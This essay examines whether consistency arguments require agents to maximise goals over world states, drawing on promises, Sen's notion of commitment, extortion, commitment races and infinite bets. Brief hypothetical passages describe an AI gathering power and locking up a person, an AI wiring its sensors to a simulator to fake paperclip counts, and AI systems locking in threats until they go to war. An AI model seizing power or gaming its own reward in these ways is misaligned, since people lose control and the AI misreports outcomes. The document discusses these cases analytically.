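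An agent can still have inconsistent preferences about histories. Suppose that, with every other detail filled in, Ines preferred keeping her promise to lending the car, lending the car to sending the pages by courier, and sending them by courier to keeping her promise. Her preferences would form a cycle, but nobody could observe it in what she does, because only one complete history happens. One would have to ask her about it. A money pump couldn't reveal the cycle either, since a pump has to bring the agent back to an option it held before, and every trade adds something to the history.

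### Two definitions of consistent behaviour

Ngo offers two definitions of consistency for an agent's behaviour over time, as opposed to its preferences at one moment.

On his state-based definition, each world state has a fixed value, and what the agent did earlier makes no difference to it. The worth of being in a state s is its own value plus whatever the agent can expect to get from there by acting as well as possible:

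V(s) = u(s) + max over a of E[V(s′)]

Here a is an action and s′ is the state it leads to, which may depend on chance. Behaviour is consistent if some set of values u makes each of the agent's choices the best available. On the history-based definition, the agent ranks entire courses of events, and behaviour is consistent if it fits some such ranking. Shah's construction always provides a ranking that fits.

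The state-based definition allows more than Wentworth's theorem about the van and its depots, where only the final state had value. Ines can value each free Sunday as it passes. She could also value having the pages in the letterbox. An earlier delivery would then score higher, but by the same amount even if she had promised to come on Monday. To capture the promise itself, the state would have to include a record of what she has promised and whether she has done it. The thousand-year book would need a record of every year, and the more of the past a state records, the less it differs from a history.

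Ngo also raises the problem that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who comes back to San Francisco is sunburnt, a little older and has new memories, so strictly speaking she has not gone in a circle. We usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think they are being inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing. But no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about that memory, or about the rustling of leaves. To say that the traveller has gone in a circle, we have to sort states by the features that matter to people and leave out those that extend over time, such as a whole song. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

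Step 3 therefore faces a dilemma. If the agent has to rank world states, described coarsely enough that it can return to one, then consistency rules out some behaviour, perhaps including the traveller's. But it also requires Ines to break her word for €20. If the agent may rank histories, Ines can keep her promise, but the diner can also keep paying for the waiter's trips, and no behaviour counts as inconsistent. Ngo knows of no theorem that favours ranking states over histories, and he thinks ranking histories describes most people better, because nearly everyone sometimes acts from duty or from a view of what kind of person to be.

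### Letting some of the past count

An obvious solution is to count only some features of a history. One proposal, made in reply to Ngo, puts two histories in the same group if no process that shapes agents in our world, such as evolution or training, is likely to select for one over the other. The agent may then rank only the groups. This deals with the twitching robot example, because no such process is likely to select for one exact pattern of twitches over another. Ngo answered that the argument now rests on facts about which goals agents tend to have, and that the theorems about consistency add little to those facts.

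His answer is right about prediction. But when we ask whether Ines has made a mistake, her own values can supply the list of features. Suppose she cares about hours, money and whether she has kept her promises. The stranger who bought and sold her hours has still exploited her, because the deadline she had promised to meet would have been just as safe if she had turned down both deals. The loss might be excusable if she also cared about obliging a returning client. So the demand for consistency still matters a good deal once the list is fixed, but the theorems don't determine what belongs on the list, and they allow it to include promises.

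Programmers could write such a list into a machine's utility function. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* describes a trading program built on another one, A, which maximises only profit. The new program gets 1 point for copying A's trade when that trade is legal, 1 point for not trading when A's trade would be illegal, and 0 otherwise. It maximises utility as strictly as A does, but it gives up the illegal profits, which is a loss under A's utility function but not under its own. The essay notes that preferences over histories also allow rules that require memory, such as never being the first to cheat a partner.

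Byrnes proposes combining two kinds of preference in an imaginary AI whose job is to make paperclips. The AI scores each plan on how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control, then picks a plan that does well on both. Someone looking only at a later world state could count the paperclips but couldn't tell whether humans had remained in control, because the AI could have taken power from everyone and given it back by then. Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to care about the distant future, but he argues that they can also care about other things, as people do.

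Byrnes's critics in the comments doubted that this solves much. One pointed out that earlier attempts to design an AI that accepts being switched off had already used utilities over histories, at least in their formal papers, so they can't have failed because they were restricted to future states. Another asked for a small worked model that expresses "humans remain in control" mathematically. Byrnes accepts that it is an open question how an AI would learn that idea and what it would do in situations where the idea breaks down. These are serious difficulties for a designer trying to specify a commitment, but they don't show that an agent with one would be inconsistent.

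### Choosing against one's own ranking

So far Ines has treated her promise as one of the things she prefers. The economist Amartya Sen doubted that commitments are preferences. Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that Sen distinguished three motives in *Rational Fools* (1977). People act from self-interest when they pursue their own welfare, which in this sense depends only on the goods they enjoy themselves. They act from sympathy when the welfare of others affects their own. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* quotes Sen's definition of the third motive, commitment, as choosing an act that one believes will bring one less welfare than another available act. His standard case is following a rule of conduct. Sen allows that a saint's commitments and welfare might coincide, but they must diverge in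 some possible circumstances.

Sen complained that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect their interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think they should do and describe what they actually choose. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He thought real choices are often a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare "may be just one" (quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments*, 2012).

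In later work he went further and argued that committed people may not be pursuing a goal of their own. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, compares this with Sen's idea of acting on an "as-if" ranking that differs from the agent's true preferences. Suppose Ines and her colleague Tomas proofread each other's work, and each wants only to save time. A careful check takes an hour and saves the other person three. Each saves an hour by skimming, whatever the other does, so if both follow their preferences, they both skim and gain nothing. If both act as if they ranked careful checking first, each comes out two hours ahead. They satisfy their true preferences better by not acting on them, and an observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that they enjoy proofreading.

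Whether this is choice against preference depends on what "preference" means. The philosopher Daniel Hausman recommends using the word for a ranking that takes everything into account, including moral reasons. In that sense, Ines prefers to check carefully, and her commitment helped produce her ranking instead of overriding it. The essay on quitting smoking uses Hausman's definition and concludes that Sen's attack on rational choice theory fails, because commitments don't compete with desires as he supposed. The same is true if a preference is what the agent would choose when offered both options. This seems a good answer to the claim that no ranking can fit a committed person. But it doesn't support step 3, because the ranking now covers what people do as well as how things turn out.

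### Rewriting a rule as a ranking

Some moral philosophers have tried to extend this answer to every moral rule, which they call consequentialising. They turn "never break a promise" into a preference about outcomes by counting a broken promise as part of the outcome and ranking any outcome that contains one below any that doesn't.

The rewriting gets harder when breaking one promise would prevent other breaches. Suppose that unless Ines breaks her word today, two of her colleagues will break theirs tomorrow. The rule still requires her to keep it, so the ranking has to count her own breaches as worse than other people's. Strictly read, the rule also forbids her to break her word today even if that would prevent her from breaking it twice tomorrow. A ranking can reproduce this if it orders histories by the date of her first breach, with later dates better. But it then places a life with a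 single breach at twenty below a life of constant promise-breaking that starts at twenty-one. Hardly anyone who keeps promises believes the first life is worse, so although the ranking selects the acts the rule requires, it doesn't describe what Ines thinks is good.

A different doubt, raised in a comment in *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*, is that although a rule-based way of behaving can be recast as a criterion over histories, writing out the criterion would very likely take about 2^(10⁸⁰) symbols. That estimate looks far too high for any rule that people can state briefly. Shah's construction needs only a description of the rule plus one line that awards a point for following it, and the function for the law-abiding trader is hardly longer than the description of A and the law.

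Rules can always be rewritten as preferences, but only by ranking histories. An agent with rules can therefore count as maximising utility, but this doesn't show that it should exchange its rules for goals about world states, since the ranking was built to favour exactly the actions the rules required.

### Loopholes

Goals about outcomes still have a practical advantage. Suppose Ines has promised a novelist not to show anyone an unpublished manuscript. She could keep this promise to the letter and still leave the pages on a desk in a shared office. A rival publisher who knows how narrowly she reads her promises could exploit this by offering her a free desk in his building. If her goal were instead that the text stay secret until publication, she would lock it away and turn down the desk.

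In the comments on Byrnes's June 2025 essay *Foom and Doom 2*, a critic of rules compared two machines that each build a successor. A machine with a preference against committing murder itself won't necessarily give its successor the same preference, but a machine that wants more humans to live will make sure its successor wants this too. Because changing oneself is much like building a successor, the critic expected bare rules to be less durable than goals. He added that even an agent that sincerely wants to respect a rule will look for ways to achieve everything else it wants without breaking it, and will see what it finds as clever solutions rather than loopholes.

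Decent people may not seem to treat the rule against murder as a limit only on their own actions. The critic's explanation was that many of their goals about suffering and death support their aversion to murder. A preference without such support is more like disgust at picking up insects. Someone may endorse that disgust and still be happy to let another person, or a robot, pick them up.

A defender of rules replied that integrity is a better comparison than disgust. If an employer asked someone who values honesty and loyalty for their own sake to design a successor with the same qualities, that person would try to pass them on, or would at least say openly that they weren't going to do the job well. They wouldn't look for loopholes, because part of being loyal is not wanting to find any. The defender also found it strange that someone could endorse a rule for their own future self but not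 for a successor, since a future self is a kind of successor.

The critic granted that such a person would pass the test, but said that the example assumes the agent already has higher-order wishes that protect its rules. He said that nobody knows how to build wishes that survive as a machine becomes more intelligent and gets more options. His own honesty, he said, depends mostly on consequences, such as whether the other person understands what he is doing and ends up better off by their own standards, with a few soft rules to stop him from rationalising. The defender thought that developers could test for these qualities if the machine wasn't deceiving them, but accepted that there was a substantial chance of catastrophe.

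The critic has the stronger case on narrow rules, as the example of Ines's desk shows. But the defender's example suggests that the problem is their narrowness, not caring about one's own conduct. Goals about final outcomes have loopholes too. In the same exchange, Byrnes imagined an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock that person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can and hand that power over years later. The plan fails if the AI instead wants the person to have power the whole time. This second goal doesn't mention the AI's own actions, so a successor could share it without any extra mechanism, yet it isn't a goal about a final world state.

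The critic was happy to call this a goal about consequences, and said that nobody he knew had argued that rational agents can care only about the distant future. Another commenter, who also disagreed with Byrnes, expected advanced AI to have utilities over the whole course of events rather than future states. So even the strongest sceptics of rules in this exchange did not defend step 3 in its strict form. Their argument supports replacing narrow rules with goals about what happens over a period of time.

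Many of Ines's commitments would survive that replacement. For example, her promise to the novelist would become the goal that the manuscript stays secret until publication. But others would not, such as a promise to a widow to translate her late husband's letters personally. Ines can't keep that promise by finding someone who would do it equally well, even if the widow would receive the same pages and never learn who translated them.

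## Whether consistency protects an agent from others

Marek gives piano lessons at home on Saturdays. A neighbour threatens to hire a drum kit for $10 and play it through next Saturday's lessons unless Marek pays $90. The noise would force Marek to refund $100 in fees. His preferences about money are fully consistent, and he always picks the best outcome still open to him. If he believes the neighbour, he pays, because losing $90 is better than losing $100.

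| What happens | Marek | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | $0 | $0 |
| Threat, and Marek pays | −$90 | +$90 |
| Threat, Marek refuses, neighbour drums | −$100 | −$10 |

By the standards of the money pump arguments, Marek has made no mistake. If the neighbour really will drum, Marek has no better option than paying once he hears the threat, so his choice isn't dominated. The neighbour has manipulated him without exploiting any flaw in his preferences, so making them more consistent would not help. His consistency may even make things worse, because anyone who knows how he ranks outcomes can predict that he will pay any sum below $100, which gives the neighbour a reason to make the threat.

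Suppose instead that Marek never pays people who threaten him, and the neighbour knows this. The neighbour would then gain nothing from a threat and lose $10 by carrying it out, so he has no reason to make one. But if he drums anyway, out of spite or because he doubts Marek's resolve, Marek loses $100 instead of the $90 he would have paid. Refusing costs Marek $10 more than paying for each threat a neighbour carries out, and saves him $90 for each threat his reputation prevents. If ten neighbours would threaten someone who pays, refusing breaks even if it deters one of them and is better if it deters more.

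### The power to bind oneself

The neighbour has a difficulty too, because once Marek has refused, drumming costs $10 and gains nothing. A neighbour who always picked the best outcome still open to him would leave the drums in the shop. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the threatener has no incentive to carry out such a threat either before or after it fails, but he has an incentive to bind himself to it in advance. He might stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent who gets paid only for carrying it out.

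Binding oneself also works in ordinary bargaining. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and he can prove this to the seller. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than no sale has to accept. Again, nothing is wrong with the seller's preferences. The seller's best answer is to find the third party and pay for the buyer's release from the bet.

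Schelling lists several defences for someone who expects a threat. One is to act before the threatener can make his threat, by doing what he wants to prevent. Police officers who write a car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver can't be threatened into tearing it up. Another is to be out of reach, since a racketeer can't sell protection to someone he never finds at home. A third is to be too obstinate to heed threats, or to seem so, though real obstinacy works best because it is the most convincing. But the threatener has to see these defences before he commits himself. If Marek's stubbornness becomes clear only after the neighbour has committed himself to drumming, both lose.

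### When carrying it out makes things worse

Someone who has bound himself with a contract has little left to decide. It is less clear whether a rational person can refuse or retaliate merely because he earlier decided to. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that he can, but later partly withdrew the claim.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) compares two stories about farmers. In the first, you help me with my harvest because I have sincerely assured you that I will help with yours a week later. When your turn comes, I would do better to stay at home. But if I keep my word, I end up better off than if I had given no assurance, because without it I would have harvested alone. In the second story, we share the upkeep of a lane that runs past my farm to yours. You plan to stop helping, knowing that I need the lane and will maintain it alone. I threaten to let it fall into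 ruin if you do. If you stop anyway and I carry out the threat, I end up worse off than if I had never threatened you.

Gauthier holds that it is rational to carry out a commitment, even at a loss, if the agent can expect to end up better off than if it had made no such commitment. Most assurances pass this test, but a single threat that has failed to deter normally does not. A rational agent who knows this can't sincerely make the threat, because nobody can sincerely intend to do what they expect to have good reason not to do.

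The result changes when the threat is part of a policy, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating once may lose money, but by Gauthier's test the firm should still do it if it is better off than it would have been without the policy. The test still rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if they failed. No past benefit of the policy could make up for that disaster, so a rational agent would not carry out the threat, and others would know it. This is the main change from his earlier view, which allowed any threat that was worth making at the time.

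Marek's refusal can pass the same test. If his reputation has deterred even one neighbour, he can refuse up to eight others who come anyway and still be better off than if he had always paid. But refusing would fail the test if the neighbour threatened to burn down his house and no earlier savings came close to its value. Gauthier suggests that threats might never be worthwhile among fully rational people, because the rational response may be a policy of resisting them.

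Nuclear deterrence raises the same problem with much higher stakes. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) describes a superpower that wants as little harm as possible to come to anyone. Its enemy will attack unless the superpower intends to retaliate, so forming that intention serves its aim. But if an attack comes, retaliation would only kill more people. Gauthier had argued that retaliating is rational because it was rational to intend it. The philosopher Mark Vorobej argued instead that a rational agent can't intend to retaliate, because retaliating would be irrational.

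MacIntosh proposes that, before any attack, the superpower come to value retaliation for its own sake, because having that preference is the best way to prevent harm. If an attack comes, it will then prefer retaliating to any alternative. Its preferences are consistent both before and after the change, but only the later ones deter an attack. So consistency doesn't determine whether the superpower is protected. The drawback is that if deterrence fails, the superpower will retaliate, which it originally wanted to avoid.

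The superpower may also face an enemy who would have attacked even if it expected retaliation. MacIntosh's solution is for the superpower to value retaliation only against attackers who could have been deterred by expecting it. Marek could try something similar by paying only those neighbours who would have threatened him even if they expected him to refuse. But this gives every neighbour a reason to seem impossible to deter, so the exception is safe only if Marek can tell who is pretending.

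### Choosing a policy before the other side does

A defender of consistency can reply that Marek should rank whole policies instead of the two outcomes left after the threat. Paying whenever someone threatens him leads to a loss of $90, while refusing leads to no threat and no loss, at least if the neighbour can tell which policy he has. Expected utility theory allows an agent to choose between policies, so a consistent agent can choose the policy of refusing.

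This is a good reply, but it requires more than consistency. Marek has to stick to the policy after a threat arrives, when paying would be cheaper, which takes the resolute choice that defenders of planning recommend. His policy must also depend on how the danger arose. If a storm were coming and $90 of boarding would save him $100 of damage, he should buy the boarding. The sums are the same in the neighbour's offer, and the only difference is that in that case someone created the danger in order to be paid. An agent that chose each act by the final balance it led to would have to treat the two cases alike.

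The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, uses "consequentialists" for agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone set up their options maliciously. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless a reputation for giving in would hurt them enough. Between two such agents, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver wins by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Each driver therefore wants to do it first, and if both do it at once, they crash.

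Schelling had described the same danger in bargaining by letter. Suppose everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and a seller bargain face to face, whoever first swears to a price this way gets it. If they bargain by post, each may sign a letter containing the oath before the other's arrives. If the buyer has sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although any price between the lowest the seller would otherwise have accepted and $20,000 would have suited them both.

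The race depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, rather than strictly on clock time, since a commitment can influence only those who find out about it or predict it. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking very hard, because it might discover something about the other side that would force it to give in. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish bullies severely. Each counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds a fair split, but they use slightly different formulas for what is fair. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war. Each had ranked policies and chosen to be a refuser.

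Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a serious problem. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but he thinks machines could bind themselves much more easily by changing their own code. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more hopeful ("ASI" means AI far more capable than people). But it accepts that a commitment alone is not enough, because two sides that commit before checking what the other has done may each find that the other has committed to carrying out a severe threat.

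Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because checking what the other has done takes time, both may lock in their demands before finding out that they total 120%. Each system could be told to withdraw its demand if the two are incompatible, but a rival that knew this could make a high demand and wait for the withdrawal. Each system therefore has a reason to make its commitment unconditional.

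The organisation, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, therefore looks for ways to make failed bargaining less harmful without changing how anyone bargains. One is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target that goal instead of its original ones. Marek might decide to treat a cheap vase as if it were worth $100, and pay as readily to save the vase as to save his lessons. If smashing the vase costs the neighbour less than hiring drums, the neighbour will threaten the vase instead. If the bargaining then breaks down, Marek loses only a cheap vase. This doesn't stop the extortion, because Marek still pays as often as before. The other side may also suspect that an agent with less to lose will demand more. And surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

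### Acting as if everyone could see

Marek's policy works only if the neighbour knows about it. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) proposes deciding as if others had such knowledge. He says he chooses the action whose consequences he likes best, but when he imagines choosing an action, he pretends that this causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it.

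Suppose a rival publisher offers Ines €500 to see the manuscript the novelist showed her in confidence. If the novelist had known she would accept, he would never have hired her, and she would have lost a job worth €2,000. Under Christiano's rule, Ines counts that €2,000 as a cost of accepting, even though she already has the manuscript. The rule also gives Marek a reason to refuse to pay. He has to imagine that his neighbour knew from the start what he would do, in which case the neighbour would threaten him only if he were going to pay.

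Christiano knows that choices don't change the past, but he argues that people form their expectations of him entirely from their past dealings with him, their dealings with people like him, his reputation, their own reasoning about him, and their attempts to read his character. Each of these, he says, gives him some reason to act as the rule recommends.

Christiano argues that people react more strongly to misconduct that was unlikely to come to light, which makes secrecy a weaker excuse for an exception than it first appears. As a rough estimate, if a 5% chance of discovery leads to a reaction ten times as strong as a 50% chance does, the expected penalty is the same, since 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 × 1.

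The rule doesn't make every promise unbreakable or every threat worth carrying out. Christiano says he would not bomb Moscow if Russia invaded Latvia just because, in theory, being vindictive enough guarantees peace. He originally said that if people wronged him because they expected no consequences, he was willing to harm them even if he gained nothing directly. Six years later, he wrote that he still broadly endorsed the rule but was mostly unwilling to retaliate unless the other person had accepted the risk, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit.

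Benjamin Hoffman, who endorses something similar, objects that the rule gives too much power to hostile observers. In *Taking integrity literally* (Hoffman 2017), he considers someone deciding whether to hide Anne Frank's family from the Nazis, whose neighbours support the regime and would be appalled to learn what kind of person he is. If he must imagine that they know, their disapproval counts against hiding the family. Christiano replied that the person need only imagine his neighbours knowing that he would act subversively if his views were drastically different from theirs. Hoffman answers that this isn't safe to reveal either, because such regimes punish people for thinking independently, even if they agree with the regime.

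His objection applies well beyond that case. A group can put pressure on someone who follows the rule by declaring almost any act a test of loyalty, and a violent enough gang can make him give up his principles. Under Christiano's rule, someone who cared enough about the family's lives might still hide them, but the group could keep raising the penalty. Hoffman thinks the neighbours' disappointment should have practical weight but almost no moral weight. He suspects the solution is to separate dealings in which people are trying to share information from those in which they are trying to conceal it, and to do this through principles rather than a new calculation each time.

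Both writers have a point, because being predictable protects an agent from some people and exposes him to others. An extortionist who learns that Marek won't pay goes elsewhere, but a regime that learns what someone would do comes to arrest him. An agent whose rule is to act as if others are always watching still needs a way to decide whose reactions should count, and consistency doesn't provide one.

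### False evidence

Schelling distinguishes deceiving people about facts from the tactics of commitment. A buyer might lie about his income or the size of his family. Someone making a threat might pretend that carrying it out would do him little harm, or that he wants revenge badly enough not to mind the harm.

A consistent agent reacts predictably to a bluff. If Marek thinks the probability that the neighbour will drum is p, refusing has an expected cost of $100 × p and paying costs $90. He therefore pays whenever p is above 0.9, so the neighbour only has to convince him that drumming is more than 90% likely. The neighbour could do this by leaving a hired drum kit on the porch, with no intention of playing it. If Marek never pays, this particular bluff gets the neighbour nothing.

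But refusing threats doesn't protect an agent from lies that involve no threat, such as the false report of a cheaper rival that led Ines to cut her fee. Suppose she has quoted €400 for the job and then sees a rival's forged offer of €200, which she is 80% sure is real. If she keeps her price, she expects to get the job only if the offer is fake, so her expected income is 0.2 × €400 = €80. If she matches the offer, she gets €200 for certain. So she cuts her fee and loses €200 she could have had. Her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and no Dutch book would work against her. The axioms govern how she combines her beliefs with her preferences, but she can't use them to check whether a document is genuine.

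Checking the evidence would help more. Schelling notes that truths are easier to prove than falsehoods, because an honest person can produce a doctor's report or audited accounts. Penalties for false statements make such evidence more convincing. If Ines asked to telephone the rival, a truthful client could agree much more easily than one who had forged the offer.

An agent whose goal concerns its own observations is vulnerable to a more extreme trick. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* describes Clippy, an imaginary AI that is supposed to fill the world with paperclips. If Clippy's real goal is to observe as many paperclips as possible, it could connect its sensors to a simulator and watch an endless supply. The essay's concern is that Clippy would do this to itself, but anyone who wanted Clippy out of the way could do it too, and Clippy would have no reason to object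 by its own standards.

### Sure losses from infinitely many choices

In the examples so far, everyone who lost money lost it to a threat or a lie. Agents with consistent preferences can also make choices that lose money for certain, even when they know all the facts, if there are infinitely many choices. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a set of bets that they credit to the philosopher Vann McGee. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Each bet wins or loses money only in the cases shown.

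| | First tails on toss 1 | First tails on toss 2 | First tails on toss 3 | Never tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | |
| All bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Bet 4 also pays $45 if the first tails comes on toss 4, and the series continues this way for ever. Every bet is favourable on its own. The second has an expected value of ¼ × $9 − ½ × $4 = $0.25, the third is worth $0.125, and each later one is worth half as much as the last. However many bets someone takes, the expected total stays below $2 and above zero. Yet someone who takes all of them loses $1 whatever happens, because each win comes with a slightly larger loss on the next bet.

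One possible solution is to cap an agent's utilities, so that the prizes can't keep growing in value. Arntzenius and colleagues don't want to impose a cap, and it would not help with their other main example, in which the prize is a single apple. Satan has cut the apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. Her first priority is to stay in the Garden of Eden, and her second is to eat as much of the apple as she can. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, since one piece never makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

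If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she can see the mistake and take a large finite number. There is no best number, since she could always have taken one more. If she decides on one piece at a time, she needs to bind herself, for example by irrevocably committing to take the first million pieces and no others. An ordinary plan isn't enough, because after a million pieces she would have a good reason to take another. If she can't bind herself, and she is sure that taking one piece has no effect on her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They attribute her loss to her inability to bind herself, not to irrationality.

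Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence would have surprising consequences for other disputes in decision theory and should probably be rejected. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that Eve is vulnerable to something very like a money pump, although her preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if neither binding nor any similar solution works, money pump arguments are invalid, because a sure loss would not show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences.

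Nobody will ever offer infinitely many bets, so these cases pose no practical danger. But they weaken the general inference from a sure loss to a fault in the agent's preferences. A defender of money-pump arguments can restrict the inference to finite series, but then has to explain why the number of choices matters.

### Conflict within the agent

Eve couldn't rely on herself to stop at a million pieces. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* looks at agents with this problem in ordinary life. The essay points out that a money pump takes time, so an agent can avoid one only if its earlier and later selves work together. It treats the agent at each moment as a separate player in a game with the agent's later selves.

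Dean wants to be hard-working and stays up late every night to get things done. If he went to bed early, he would get a little less done today but could do much more tomorrow. But he doesn't trust himself to work tomorrow, so he thinks an early night would be wasted. Because he never tries it, he never finds out whether he would have worked the next day. Charlie has the same habit for a different reason. After a late night she gets little done, feels too guilty to stop early, and starts the next day tired again.

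The essay also gives a mathematical version in which each momentary self correctly predicts what later selves will do and makes the best choice it can, yet the agent as a whole does badly. The selves all want the same total reward, so the failure comes from distrust, not conflicting preferences. An outsider can also exploit this distrust, because if Marek expects to give in on Saturday morning, his refusal on Wednesday is only a bluff.

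The essay suggests a shared identity as a remedy. A recovering alcoholic thinks of herself as someone who doesn't drink, and expects to go on thinking so. She may not calculate how one drink would affect her confidence in her later self. The essay conjectures that such a self-image can replace much of the reasoning about what later selves will do, but doesn't yet prove it. Identity can also keep a bad pattern going, as it does with Charlie and Dean.

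The essay about Clippy suggests that inconsistency can protect an agent. In its main example, Alice wants to be successful but can judge her success only by how successful she feels. Rejection by a prestigious university would make her feel less successful, so she is inclined to apply to a worse one that will certainly take her. But she also wants to see herself as someone her friend considers successful, and she feels guilty about playing safe. The guilt leads her to apply to the better university, and she ends up more successful than if she had only tried to feel successful. The essay compares this to hedging, because an agent that switches between two goals is less likely to cheat its way to either.

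A sequel, *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, treats preferences as competing for the agent's attention. Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member, and these preferences rarely conflict until his family cooks him chicken for Christmas. The preference he acts against keeps bothering him and affects what he does later. If he eats the chicken, he may give money to an animal charity, and if he refuses it, he may be especially kind to his relatives. A single ranking applied once at the dinner table might not capture these later effects.

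A commenter on the first essay doubted that inconsistency is what keeps people from cheating themselves. He thought people often do cheat themselves, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing and not just the feeling of having it. The author agreed that people often cheat themselves, but wanted to explain why they don't do it to the point of death. The commenter's explanation fits Alice's case at least as well as the author's does. If she had wanted to succeed, and not merely to feel successful, she would have had no reason to avoid the better university and no need for a second goal.

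The essay's argument concerns an agent's own measures of success, and would have to be extended considerably to cover threats from others. Suppose Marek is torn between keeping the peace and standing up for himself, and pays half the time when his neighbour threatens him. The neighbour gains $90 if Marek pays and loses $10 if Marek refuses, since he is then bound to carry out the threat. He still makes the threat because he can expect to gain ½ × $90 − ½ × $10 = $40. He would lose money on average only if Marek refused more than nine times in ten.

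## Whether losses push agents towards consistency

An agent that others can pump may have a reason to change its preferences, but whether it will is a separate question. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview in which the two questions had different answers. A student had priced two bets, with prizes in points, and had also chosen between them.

| | Win | Lose | Average result | His latest price |
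|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 (11 chances in 36) | 150 (25 in 36) | +385 | 550 |
| Bet B | 400 (35 in 36) | 100 (1 in 36) | +386 | 400 |

He chose B over A three times but put a higher price on A each time, a pattern known as a preference reversal. Lichtenstein then took him through a money pump. He paid her 550 points for A, swapped it for B, which he preferred, and sold B back to her for 401, leaving him with neither bet and 149 fewer points.

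The student saw the loss at once, and joked about his good reasoning. But he couldn't find an answer he wanted to change. He was sure he would be happier playing B, and he thought 400 was the right price for it. Pricing A below 400 would have made him look rational, but A was worth more than that to him. He said he might change something if he had much longer to think.

### Whether the loss is a reason

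The student assumed that losing points was bad, but it is less obvious that an inconsistent agent must see its losses as bad. Suppose Ines is indifferent between an apple and €1, and also between an apple and €2. She can buy an apple for €2 and sell it for €1 without minding either trade, so by these values she is no worse off with €1 less. If a loaf of bread is worth €2 to her, it is worth both one apple and two apples, so her values for bread are inconsistent too. If she keeps reasoning like this, she will end up indifferent between almost all options, including having more consistent values or less consistent ones.

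Her circular preferences over pizza toppings raise the same puzzle. She would rather have a mushroom slice than the same slice and a penny less. But she lost the penny through three swaps that she considered improvements, and it isn't clear why one comparison should outweigh three. AI Impacts leaves open whether an inconsistent creature should, by its own standards, want to become consistent.

The puzzle depends on the assumption that a series of improvements is itself an improvement. Ines needs it to conclude that losing a penny is a gain, but circular preferences already violate it. The student never suggested that he had gained from the trades. People who notice that two of their values clash don't usually decide that nothing matters to them, just as people who notice a contradiction in their beliefs don't start believing everything.

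Most agents therefore do have a reason to change something. Ines's preference for more money affects nearly everything she does, while her preference between onion and mushroom affects very little, so it makes sense for her to give up the topping preference. But this reason depends on how much she cares about each, and someone who cared more about toppings than money might not have it.

### From a reason to a change

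AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what has to be true before an agent will reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- The possible loss motivates it to become consistent, instead of leading it to conclude that losing money is good.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

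The student detected the problem with help, but he had only points at stake and couldn't make himself prefer A. AI Impacts describes two other routes to consistency that don't require the agent to change itself. The people or processes that produce an agent may make it more consistent, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. Suppose you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI is consistent by its own standards, but you have a reason to change it because the two of you together could have done better.

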